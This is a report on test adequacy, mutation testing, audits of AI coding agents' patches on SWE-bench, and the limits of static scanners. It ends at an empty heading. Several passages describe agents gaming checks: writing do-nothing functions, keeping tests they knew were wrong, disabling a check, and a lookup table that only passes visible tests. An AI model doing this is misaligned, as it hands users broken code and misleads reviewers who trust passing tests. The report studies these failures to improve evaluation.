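The example of the empty adding function comes from research by Niedermayr and colleagues, who used a cruder kind of mutant. They deleted the whole body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) instead of changing one comparison, then ran the tests again. If the method had to return a value, they made it return a fixed one, such as 0 in one copy and 1 in another. They called a method pseudo-tested if tests ran it but none failed when its body was gone.

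Researchers who studied 14 Java projects considered the share of pseudo-tested methods acceptable for unit tests. They did not consider it acceptable for system tests that compare the end result, because these tests run a lot of code whose effects they never check. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%.

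Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects with more than 28,000 methods and found pseudo-tested methods in every project. They then went through 101 examples with developers from three of the projects, who thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. This somewhat supports trusting mature test suites, because it suggests that most gaps of this kind are in places where developers who know the program do not expect much harm.

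However, those developers were judging the risk that someone might later break working code. When an agent writes a new method that the tests run without checking, the method may never have worked at all. During the Bun rewrite, some agents wrote functions that compiled but did nothing. Such a function would have passed the existing tests if they had only pseudo-tested it.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) applied a similar idea to agents' patches. They took 6,728 patches that had passed the tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and undid one block of changed code at a time. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch could be undone without causing a test to fail, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches. They then ran generated inputs through the program with and without these blocks, and found that 89%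 of the blocks they checked changed its behavior. Some of that behavior may be useful and some may be wrong, but the benchmark's tests would accept the patch in either case.

### Mutation testing at Google and Meta

Mutation analysis can require thousands of test runs for a single program. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Google ran 500 million tests a day as a gate on 60,000 code changes, and trying every possible mutant at that scale was impractical. Its system instead generates at most one mutant per line. Chen and colleagues note that Google's setup resembles the coverage-first method that did best in their experiment, although Google chose it for practical reasons.

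Using one mutant per line greatly reduces the number of mutants to run, but when a line is dense, whether the check reveals a gap depends on which mutant is picked. The leap-year rule is a single line. If the tests covered only 2023 and 2024, a mutant picked at random from the seven in the table would have a three in seven chance of surviving and so revealing a gap.

Meta reduces the number of mutants in another way, by concentrating on one kind of fault. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes ACH, a system that uses language models to plant faults related to a chosen concern and then write tests for them. Meta applied it to 10,795 classes from seven of its platforms, with privacy as the concern, and generated 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, but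 judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy.

ACH also uses a language model to find equivalent mutants. With simple preprocessing, 95% of the mutants it labeled equivalent really were, and it found 96% of those that existed. If it does as well on other code, it would remove part of the manual work that led Inozemtseva and Holmes to count every mutant the full suite missed as equivalent. The SWE-ABS project has also used mutants to strengthen the tests in a coding benchmark.

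### How good are the tests that agents write?

An agent that writes a feature often writes the tests for it too. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) compared agent-written tests with human-written ones in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* They deleted the existing tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust, then asked three agents to write new ones without internet access. They also renamed things in the code and removed much of the documentation to make it harder for the agents to repeat tests from their training data. For each project, they scored every suite on the same set of up to 120 mutants.

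| Average per project | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered | 93% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Mutants killed, all projects | 82% | 78% | 72% | 63% |
| Mutants killed, small projects (up to 1,000 lines) | 86% | 85% | 84% | 67% |
| Mutants killed, medium projects (1,000 to 5,000 lines) | 82% | 79% | 73% | 62% |
| Tests that still pass when the functions do nothing | 14% | 12% | 8% | 11% |

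(These scores count equivalent mutants as missed, which lowers all four columns.)

The agents' suites were clearly better on average, partly because they were bigger. On small projects, Claude Code wrote 152 tests on average where people had written 37. The lead shrank as projects grew. On the largest, with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests killed about as many mutants as the human tests, and only Claude Code's were still far ahead. Even these projects are small compared with Bun, which had more than half a million lines. The human tests were ordinary open-source ones, and Pasternak and colleagues point out that companies often have more mature suites.

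A test suite can also get a high mutation score when its expected results are wrong. Pasternak and colleagues found that in 11% of 675 Codex runs, the agent kept a test with an unsound expected result. Sometimes the test recorded behavior that the agent had already recognized as a mistake. Mutation analysis cannot detect this because it treats the current code as correct. Suppose a leap-year function wrongly checks only whether a year divides by 4, and an agent writes tests from what the code does: false for 2023, true for 2024 and true for 1900, which was not a leap year. All three tests pass, and they kill the mutant that flips the comparison. If a programmer then fixed the function, the 1900 test would fail.

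In 56% of the runs, the agent showed no sign of trying to measure coverage. It ran the tests and repaired them until they passed, without measuring which code they left out. Pasternak and colleagues then gave Codex a prompt that warned of these problems, and most measures improved on the 41 projects where they tried it. Some of the weakness may therefore be easy to correct.

Goel and colleagues studied the tests that agents add while fixing a bug. They planted 1,962 mutants in the code that agents had changed for 271 of the benchmark's tasks. The agents' new tests caught 68% of the mutants, compared with 77% for the benchmark's held-out tests and 46% for the tests that were already in the files the agents edited. The agents' tests also caught 102 of the mutants that the held-out tests missed, about a fifth of them, so a reviewer has good reason to keep the agents' tests.

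The agents' tests are weaker as evidence that the fix is right. In 52% of the patches that included tests, the agent wrote all the tests after finishing the necessary code. Only 9% showed a test that failed before the fix and passed afterward, which is the simplest way to show that the test detects the original bug. Goel and colleagues studied only patches that had passed the held-out tests, so their sample is mostly missing cases where the agent misunderstood the task and its tests probably shared the misunderstanding.

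*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compares agent-supported and human-written changes among 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a team accepted) in 391 Java projects. For changes of the same size, the odds that a pull request added tests were 50 to 58% higher when an agent had helped, and the odds that it deleted tests were 23 to 49% lower. The added tests also contained an oracle (a check on the result) more often. The lower odds of deletion are reassuring about one crude form of test tampering, at least in changes that passed review, but counting oracles does not show whether they expect the right result.

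### A perfect score on code written to pass

The tests on 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000 killed all seven mutants of the leap-year rule. Now suppose an agent that can see those tests submits this instead:

`y in (2000, 2024)`

The function returns true for the two listed years and false for every other year. It passes all four tests but gives the wrong answer for 2028. The tests missed this fault despite their perfect mutation score, because the mutants were all small changes to a correct rule and this function is not.

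Mutation analysis of the agent's own code would not expose the lookup table either. If a mutation changes 2000 to 2001 or 2024 to 2025, or reverses the answer, a test fails every time. The table would get full coverage and a perfect mutation score because it contains only the tested answers. A gate that requires a high mutation score can force an agent to write more thorough tests, but it cannot show whether the code does anything beyond passing them.

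A suite that kills 80% of mutants does not necessarily have a false-pass rate of 20%. The score weights every planted fault equally, but an agent that can run the tests has usually fixed or special-cased whatever they caught, so the faults left in its code are the ones the suite misses.

Inputs that the agent has not seen can expose special-casing, but they easily miss rare cases. Suppose the gate also tests ten hidden years chosen at random from 2001 to 2400. The lookup table is wrong for 96 of those 400 years, so the chance of catching it is about 94%. A function that just checks whether the year divides by 4 is wrong only for 2100, 2200 and 2300, so ten random years would catch it only about 7% of the time. Mutation analysis directly identifies the missing century test in that second case. To catch both special-casing and honest oversights, a team needs enough hidden inputs to expose a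 lookup table, including some chosen for the rare cases.

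## How often AI-written patches that pass the tests are wrong

A team that merges code wants to know what share of passing patches is wrong, which a mutation score doesn't measure. Researchers measure it by rechecking passing patches with a different method. They were doing this by 2015 for repair tools without language models, and have since done it for coding agents. Their figures range from 1% to 95%. Better code explains part of that range, but much of it comes from how thoroughly researchers looked for faults and what they counted as a fault.

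### Repair tools that had only the tests to go by

GenProg, an early tool for automated program repair, started with a user's faulty program, some tests that the program passed, and at least one that it failed. It made variants by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the program, ran the tests on each variant, and built new variants from those that did well. It stopped when a variant passed every test, and the tests were its only information about what the program was supposed to do.

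The developers of GenProg, a patch generation tool, reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the 414 patches behind that claim. Only 110 gave the right output on the tests GenProg had used to accept them, and only 5 were correct, so 95% of the patches that really passed were wrong. Two related tools did about as badly: 40 of 44 patches were wrong for RSRepair and 24 of 27 for AE.

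The other 304 GenProg patches passed because of faults in the harness and the test scripts. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error and did not check the image. The PHP harness ran its tests with the patched interpreter and ignored part of the exit code, so a patch that crashed the interpreter could count as a pass.

Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to removing something from the program. Often the only test of a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so GenProg could pass it by disabling the feature. One libtiff patch deleted a faulty safety check, which reopened a hole that could let an attacker run code. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

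They also repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it found no patches. The stronger gate blocked the wrong patches, but GenProg could not write correct ones.

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined the patches that two tools, SPR and Prophet, could try for 69 bugs. For 45 of the bugs, none of the possible patches was correct, and for most of the others only one was. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one. For PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any other program in the study, the ratio was only tens to one. Giving the tools more patches to try included correct ones for more bugs, but the tools often fixed fewer bugs, partly because they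 found a wrong patch that passed before they reached the right one.

The chance that a passing patch is correct also depends heavily on what information besides the tests went into writing it. Prophet first tried the patches that most resembled past human fixes. With its standard settings, correct patches were available for 19 bugs, and the first patch to pass was correct for 15 of them. With SPR, which used hand-written rules instead, the first patch to pass was correct for 11. A coding agent has read a description of the task and learned from a lot of human code, so GenProg's 95% is not a sound estimate for it.

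People can also write patches that pass one set of tests and fail another. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues used 998 faulty programs that students had submitted in a first programming course. Each assignment had two test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a correct solution. The repair tools GenProg and RSRepair used the instructor's tests to patch the programs, and the median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. The students had seen how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but not the tests themselves. Their fixes also failed generated tests, and the difference between their fixes and the tools' patches was not statistically significant. The programs were only around 20 lines long, so the 75% figure is weak evidence about large software.

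One assignment asked for the middle value of three numbers. GenProg used the generated tests to repair a student's program, and one of its patches returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. This is right for 2, 0, 1, the only generated test where that was the case, but wrong for 6, 2, 8. The student's faulty program had passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

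### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Most of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench. Its tasks are issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects have already resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the developers' fix (the reference patch), and writes its own patch. The grader then runs the test files that the developers changed as part of their fix. The agent's patch must pass the tests that failed before the fix and must not break the ones that already passed. In 2024, OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified after software engineers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and removed those with unclear instructions or unfair tests.

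The agent does not see the grader's tests, although it can run the project's existing ones and may sometimes find or remember the original fix. This setting is more favorable to the tests than a merge gate where the agent has revised its code until everything passed. But the developers wrote the grader's tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to anticipate the different mistakes that dozens of AI systems would make on the same issue.

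### Passing patches that behave differently from the reference

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers had changed. When the researchers ran each project's whole test suite, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to catch faults that the developers' tests might miss. The tool looks for differences in behavior between the agent's patch and the reference patch. It finds functions that use the changed code and prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or about 30%.

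A patch can behave differently from the reference patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide on the other 51, because the issue did not say what the program should do where the two patches differed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save certain figures to a file. Both patches fixed this, but only the reference also restored a figure's link to its drawing surface when someone reloaded it, which nobody had asked for.

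They estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong. If the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 patches, about 74 of them are wrong. Adding the 23 patches that failed the wider tests but were missed by PatchDiff gives 97 wrong patches out of 877. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. Both percentages leave out faults that neither the wider tests nor PatchDiff found.

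Half of the 22 wrong patches passed all the developers' tests. The projects include Django, scikit-learn and others that many people have used and tested for years, so the result counts against the view that passing code is rarely wrong when the test suite is mature. The result does not show how much harm the faults would have done. Eleven of the 22 patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. For example, SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program, wrongly rejected ordinary points in one mode as having "imaginary coordinates". The agent turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. GenProg got past tests in much the same way ten years earlier.

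### Tests written to catch wrong patches

Another way to find false passes is to add tests and see which patches fail. Yang (2017) did this for the older repair tools with a system called Opad, which generated extra inputs and rejected a patch if the program crashed or misused its memory. It caught 321 of 427 wrong patches. Opad needed no expected results because a crash is usually a fault in any program. A patch that gives a wrong answer without crashing is harder to catch because someone has to supply the right answer.

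Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had GPT-5 write such tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. In the first, the model wrote tests from the issue and the reference patch, then rewrote any that seemed to require one particular implementation. A program traced which lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model added tests for the lines that no test had run. In the second stage, the model deliberately wrote wrong patches that still passed the tests, then wrote new tests to reject them. These patches were much like the mutants of the previous section but closer to mistakes an agent might make. If a harmless variation on the reference patch failed a test, the model loosened that test.

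Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. The tests from the first step exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the lines that no test had run raised this only to 198, while using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

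SWE-ABS rejected 20% of the 11,041 patches. UTBoost, an earlier project that also used language models to add tests, rejected only 105 of the same patches, or 1%. A low rejection rate in an audit like this may only mean that the added tests were weak.

A high rate can also be misleading if the added tests reject correct code. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks where passing still required matching details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15% of the total. So about a tenth of the tasks produced nearly a quarter of the rejections, even after the correction. The original tests for those tasks may have been unusually weak, but some of the corrected tests may also still be too strict.

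Yu and colleagues' main example shows that it can be hard to judge whether a patch is wrong. The task was to make Django's command for opening a PostgreSQL database pass the password through an environment variable, which has to be text. The reference patch first converts the password from the settings to text. Twenty-five passing patches left this out, so they would fail for someone who had entered the password as a number, such as 12345 without quotation marks. The original test tried only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues count all 25 patches as wrong, but they do not mention numbers in their summary of the request, and Wang and colleagues might well have put these patches among their undecided ones.

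Most rejections seem to involve more than this sort of slip. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and only 7 to the wrong type of data. They also tried the method on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, so the harder tasks did not have better tests.

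### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a comparison between SWE-bench's grader and maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the grader. METR mixed in 47 of the developers' original patches and did not tell the reviewers who had written each patch.

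The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below the grader's scores, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' passing patches, even allowing for how strict or inconsistent they are with human ones.

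Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal: the patch did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. A patch refused for poor quality can still be correct, so the refusals do not mean that half of the patches malfunction. The 24 points combine all three reasons, but only the first two count as false passes here.

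The mix of functional and style problems also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches failed to do the job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than Anthropic's models. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch had to be at least 80% of the way to something the maintainer would merge. About 85% of the human patches met it. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their grader scores, so the gap is probably not just due to minor unfinished details.

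The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt and could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and METR warns that later models might do better or worse.

### Correct patches that the tests refuse

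The tests in these benchmarks also often reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for things the task had not mentioned in another 18.8%.

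For example, one task is to improve the code checker Pylint. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a patch that does the same work under another name fails. In a SymPy task, the developers' fix covered three separate issues. The task description mentions only one, but the tests check all three.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks still make up at least 16% of its 500 tasks. METR's maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one. With so few tasks, though, the true rate could be close to 20%, so the two results do not clearly conflict.

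OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In most of these, a correct patch could fail because the tests were too strict or because the instructions left out or misstated what the tests required. A review by AI agents and a researcher found that overly weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, while a panel of engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

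Those figures are much lower than the ones from SWE-ABS, which exposed at least one bad patch in half of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified and had a similar effect on Pro, but the two studies measured different things. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests were bad enough to make it unfit for use, and reviewed in depth only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues asked whether any passing patch from any agent would fail a new test. A task's tests can be sound by OpenAI's standard and still miss one agent's unusual mistake.

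### When people disagree about what is correct

All these audits depend at some point on human judgment, and people often disagree or cannot tell. In METR's audit, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had accepted. When OpenAI's engineers and its agent-based review both examined a flagged SWE-bench Pro task, their findings about what was wrong overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to call a task broken.

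Some studies don't measure disagreement between the people judging the patches. Wang and colleagues cite *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) for its finding that only 11 of 84 passing patches were correct. In that study, a single analyst judged each patch and nobody checked the verdict.

Comparing a patch with the developers' fix can also misjudge it, because a correct patch can differ from that fix. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that people had judged correct. Of these, 45 differed from the developers' version, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the program.

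Qi and colleagues report that the right verdict was clear for every patch they examined, which is believable because most of the patches had just removed a feature. Agents now write patches that are harder to judge because they handle the main case properly but differ from the reference in an edge case not covered in the issue. As obvious failures become rarer, a larger share of the remaining disputes will probably be about what the program should do, which more testing cannot settle.

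### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies of patch correctness, from the early repair tools to coding agents. They declined to calculate an overall rate because the studies count different things, as the main results above show.

| Source | What it counted | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 110 passing GenProg patches | Wrong behavior, confirmed with a new test | 95% |
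| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches from three agents | Failing the developers' full test suite | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 patches | The same, plus an estimate from 77 inspected patches | 11% |
| UTBoost, as reported by Yu and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents | Failing an added test | 1% |
| Yu and colleagues | The same 11,041 patches | Failing a different set of added tests | 15 to 20% |
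| METR | Passing patches from five models | A maintainer would not merge it, for any reason | About half, adjusted |
| OpenAI | 731 tasks, not patches | Tests too weak as the task's main flaw | 4.1 or 9.4% |

An average of these numbers would not describe any real set of patches. Even within one study, the percentage depends on the denominator. The top agent in SWE-ABS passed the original tests on 394 of the 500 tasks and the stronger tests on 311. The difference of 83 is 16.6% of all tasks but 21% of the patches that passed the original tests. The SWE-ABS total also counts the same weak test repeatedly, because up to 30 agents may have exploited the same gap, and the Django test alone accounts for 25 rejections.

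The share of *faulty* patches that a gate accepts, m, also depends on the patches that failed, so none of these figures is m. The top agent in SWE-ABS had 106 patches that failed and 83 that passed but were newly rejected. If all 189 were faulty, m is about 44%. The same calculation for the agents that Wang and colleagues studied gives roughly 97 faulty patches that passed and 623 that failed, so m is about 13%, or about 30% if all the undecided patches were wrong.

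These are rough estimates. If the tests rejected some correct patches, the estimates would be higher, because fewer patches would be faulty. The two studies searched for faults in different ways, so the gap between 13% and 44% is not evidence that tests have become less effective against newer agents. Both estimates are well above zero, even though the agents could not see the tests that decided whether their patches passed.

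### What would settle the rate

All the patches in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro is more recent, but it assessed the tasks, not the patches models wrote for them. The changes are also small. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, far less than the features and whole rewrites that teams now give to agents.

To settle how often current agents' passing patches are wrong, a study would need a random sample of their patches, each from a different task, including some that failed the tests. If about 10% of passing patches are wrong, a sample of about 400 passing patches would measure that share to within 3 percentage points. Before anyone saw a patch, people who know the project would write down what the change had to do, so that the reference patch did not become the standard by default. At least two maintainers would then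 judge each patch independently, with human-written patches mixed in. They would record functional faults separately from complaints about style, and could answer that the requirements don't determine whether a patch is correct.

For its results to apply to merge gates, the study would also have to let agents run visible tests and revise their patches in response, as they do in ordinary work, because this can change which faults get through. Counting bug reports and reversals for a year or so after the patches are merged would show how many of the false passes caused trouble for users, which no benchmark shows, although it would miss faults that nobody noticed.

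## How much a clean scanner report proves

Some wrong patches pass every test but contain a fault that a scanner could find. *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), which draws mainly on industrial projects, reports that tests and scanners found completely different defects. A clean scanner report can therefore give some assurance beyond that of a passed test suite. How much it gives depends on how many faults the scanner can detect and on how the code's author removed the warnings.

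### Patterns and data flow

Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (2022), describe two kinds of scanner. A syntactic scanner searches the code for suspicious patterns, such as calls to functions that have caused trouble before. A semantic scanner builds a model of the program, such as a graph of which functions call which, and uses it to follow values through the code.

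Suppose a C program copies a user's name into a space that holds 16 characters, using `strcpy`, which does not check whether the text fits. If the name comes from a web form, an attacker can send a longer one and overwrite other memory. If the program only copies the fixed word "guest", the call is harmless. A rule that flags every `strcpy` gives a false alarm in the second case. A scanner that tracks where data comes from can distinguish the two cases, but only if it can trace the copied text back to its source.

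These paths can be long. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* describes a bug that the company's scanner, Infer, found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code used a function's result without checking whether it was empty, and the path that led to an empty result had 61 steps and went through several other functions. Infer handles large programs by computing a short summary of each function, including what it can return, and using that summary wherever other code calls the function.

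No scanner can be right about every program, so its designers have to decide what it does when its analysis is inconclusive. If it warns whenever it cannot rule out a fault, a clean report proves that the code has no fault of that kind, but it raises many false alarms. If it warns only when the evidence for a fault is fairly strong, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults. The developers of RacerD, the part of Infer that looks for errors in parallel code, gave up on proving code free of these errors and aimed to report only real ones, so a clean RacerD report was never meant as a proof.

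A scanner can miss most bugs even when every rule is turned on. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) describes a test of SpotBugs, a popular Java scanner, on bugs that programmers had fixed by changing one statement. With even its least confident warnings switched on, SpotBugs flagged the right line for only about 12% of the bugs and produced more than 200 million warnings.

### Why programmers ignore warnings

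*Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) reports estimates that 18% to 86% of warnings are false alarms, depending on the tool. For *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, all of whom thought scanners were useful in principle. Fourteen complained about the output, including its volume and false alarms. One called a long list of warnings "a bunch of junk to sift through". Nineteen said that tools did not explain well enough what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do about it.

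*What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (Christakis and Bird, 2016) reports a survey of Microsoft developers that received 375 replies. The most common complaint was that the wrong rules were on by default, followed by unclear messages and then false alarms. Ninety percent of the developers would accept a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, but only 47% would accept 15% and only 24% would accept 20%. "Misses too many issues" ranked 14th of 15 complaints. This is understandable, because a false alarm takes up the programmer's time immediately, while the person who wrote a missed fault may never have to deal with it. When developers had to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults, they split almost evenly.

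Umann and Porkoláb's *Why do or why don’t software developers use static analysis tools?* discusses a 2024 survey in which 54% of security scanner users had not configured their tools at all. Those who had changed the settings turned rules on more often than off. For many teams, then, a clean report shows only that the code passed the vendor's default rules.

### Showing warnings during code review

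Google and Facebook found that programmers fix many more warnings when shown them at the right time. At Facebook, Infer first ran every night on the whole Android app. Infer's developers assigned 20 to 30 reported issues to programmers, who fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%. The analysis and its false-alarm rate had stayed the same.

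Programmers told the Infer team that the warnings they got during a review were about code they had just written and still had in mind. The warnings had also changed, because the nightly run covered old code and the reviews covered new code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* points out that by the time code has been in use for a while, tests and reviews have probably caught its more serious errors. In Google's surveys, developers considered 74% of the issues found at compile time to be real problems, but only 21% of those found in code already in the shared codebase.

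Google had a similar failure before it succeeded. In 2009 hundreds of its engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Google also tried showing FindBugs warnings during code review, but that timing was not enough by itself. It dropped the attempt in 2011, partly because false alarms had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

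Google's next system, Tricorder, also showed warnings in code review but had stricter rules about which ones. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and reviewers can click "Please fix". *Tricorder*, a 2015 paper about the system, defines an analyzer's not-useful rate as

not useful / (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

where "apply fix" counts the times an author accepted the tool's own correction. An analyzer with a rate of 10% or more goes on probation, and Google may switch it off if the rate passes 25%. The overall rate in 2014 was about 5%. By January 2018, reviewers were clicking "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, against 250 clicks on "Not useful".

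The not-useful rate leaves out every warning that nobody clicked on, so it is not comparable to Infer's 70%. Tricorder's style checker alone produced about 79,000 results a day in 2014, so most results probably got no click. *Tricorder* has better evidence of an effect on the code, because the number of violations of certain rules fell or stopped growing once the system began to show warnings about them.

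These successes show that people will act on warnings, not that a clean report means sound code. Google's rules may even make a clean report weaker evidence. A compiler check must never block correct code, and a check in code review may have up to 10% false alarms, which Google defines as any warnings that developers did not act on. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, many serious problems do not fit the rules for compiler checks because a tool cannot always detect them correctly. The rules that a team trusts enough to block a merge are likely to report the least.

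### Faults that raise no warning

Researchers measure what scanners miss by running them on old versions of programs with known faults. Habib and Pradel ran three scanners on 594 known bugs in 15 Java projects and checked by hand whether each promising warning pointed to the bug. Their paper, *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), reports that the scanners missed the large majority. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* puts the share found at 4.5%. Variants of existing rules could have caught some of the missed bugs, but many were specific to what the program was for and matched no general pattern.

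Lipp and colleagues ran six scanners on C programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. Even under the most lenient scoring, the best scanner found only 53% of them. The scanners did better on memory-handling errors than on, for example, wrong calculations. Most of the scanner versions were from 2018 to 2020, so current ones may do better.

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most broke a project-specific rule, such as a ban on printing to the console in certain code or a requirement that every new command come with a test. Nine free scanners with their standard settings together found 8 of the defects. CodeAssure, a commercial checker, found all 31, but Wynter's company makes it and the same team planted the defects, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

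| Source | Known faults | Tools | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habib and Pradel | 594 Java bugs | Three scanners together | 4.5% |
| *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* | Java bugs fixed in one statement | SpotBugs, all warnings on | 12% |
| Lipp and colleagues | 192 C vulnerabilities | Each of six scanners | 20 to 53% |
| Lipp and colleagues | The same 192 | Scanners combined | 31 to 70% |
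| Wynter | 31 planted defects, mostly project rules | Nine free scanners together | 26% |

(The ranges for Lipp and colleagues partly reflect different ways of scoring.)

Older tests often gave much higher figures because they used artificial flaws. Lipp and colleagues cite a result in which Infer found 79% of the flaws in a standard artificial set. Such flaws usually involve a small change to one instruction and are easier to spot than real ones. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little unless it was measured on real programs.

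Scanners that a company builds around its own code can do better. Zoncolan, Facebook's security scanner, detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than manual reviews or outside researchers did, but left more than half to other methods. *Can Static Analysis Tools Find More Defects?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2023) reports that Mehrpour and LaToza (2022) rewrote problems found in human code reviews as rules and estimated that static analysis might be able to detect up to three quarters of all bugs. But somebody has to think of each rule first, often after seeing the fault it describes.

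Language models can help with false alarms. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites work in which a model sorted thousands of scanner warnings. Of its positive verdicts, 81% were right (precision), and it found 95% of the true cases (recall). Sorting warnings cannot recover a fault that the scanner never reported, and it can discard a few real ones. A model that reads the code could find faults for which no rule exists. In Wynter's experiment, GitHub's Copilot reviewed the changes without project-specific instructions, and its comments did not significantly increase the share of defects that agents repaired. This was a hard test for a general reviewer, because many of the rules were specific to one project.

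A merge gate can also let through faults that its scanner did report. GitHub's rule, for example, ignores any alert that points to a line outside the change, but some faults arise from new and old code together. In several bug categories that Facebook examined in 2017, more than half of the bugs that programmers fixed involved more than one function, and an alert about such a bug may point to lines the change did not touch.

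### Ten flaws and three warnings

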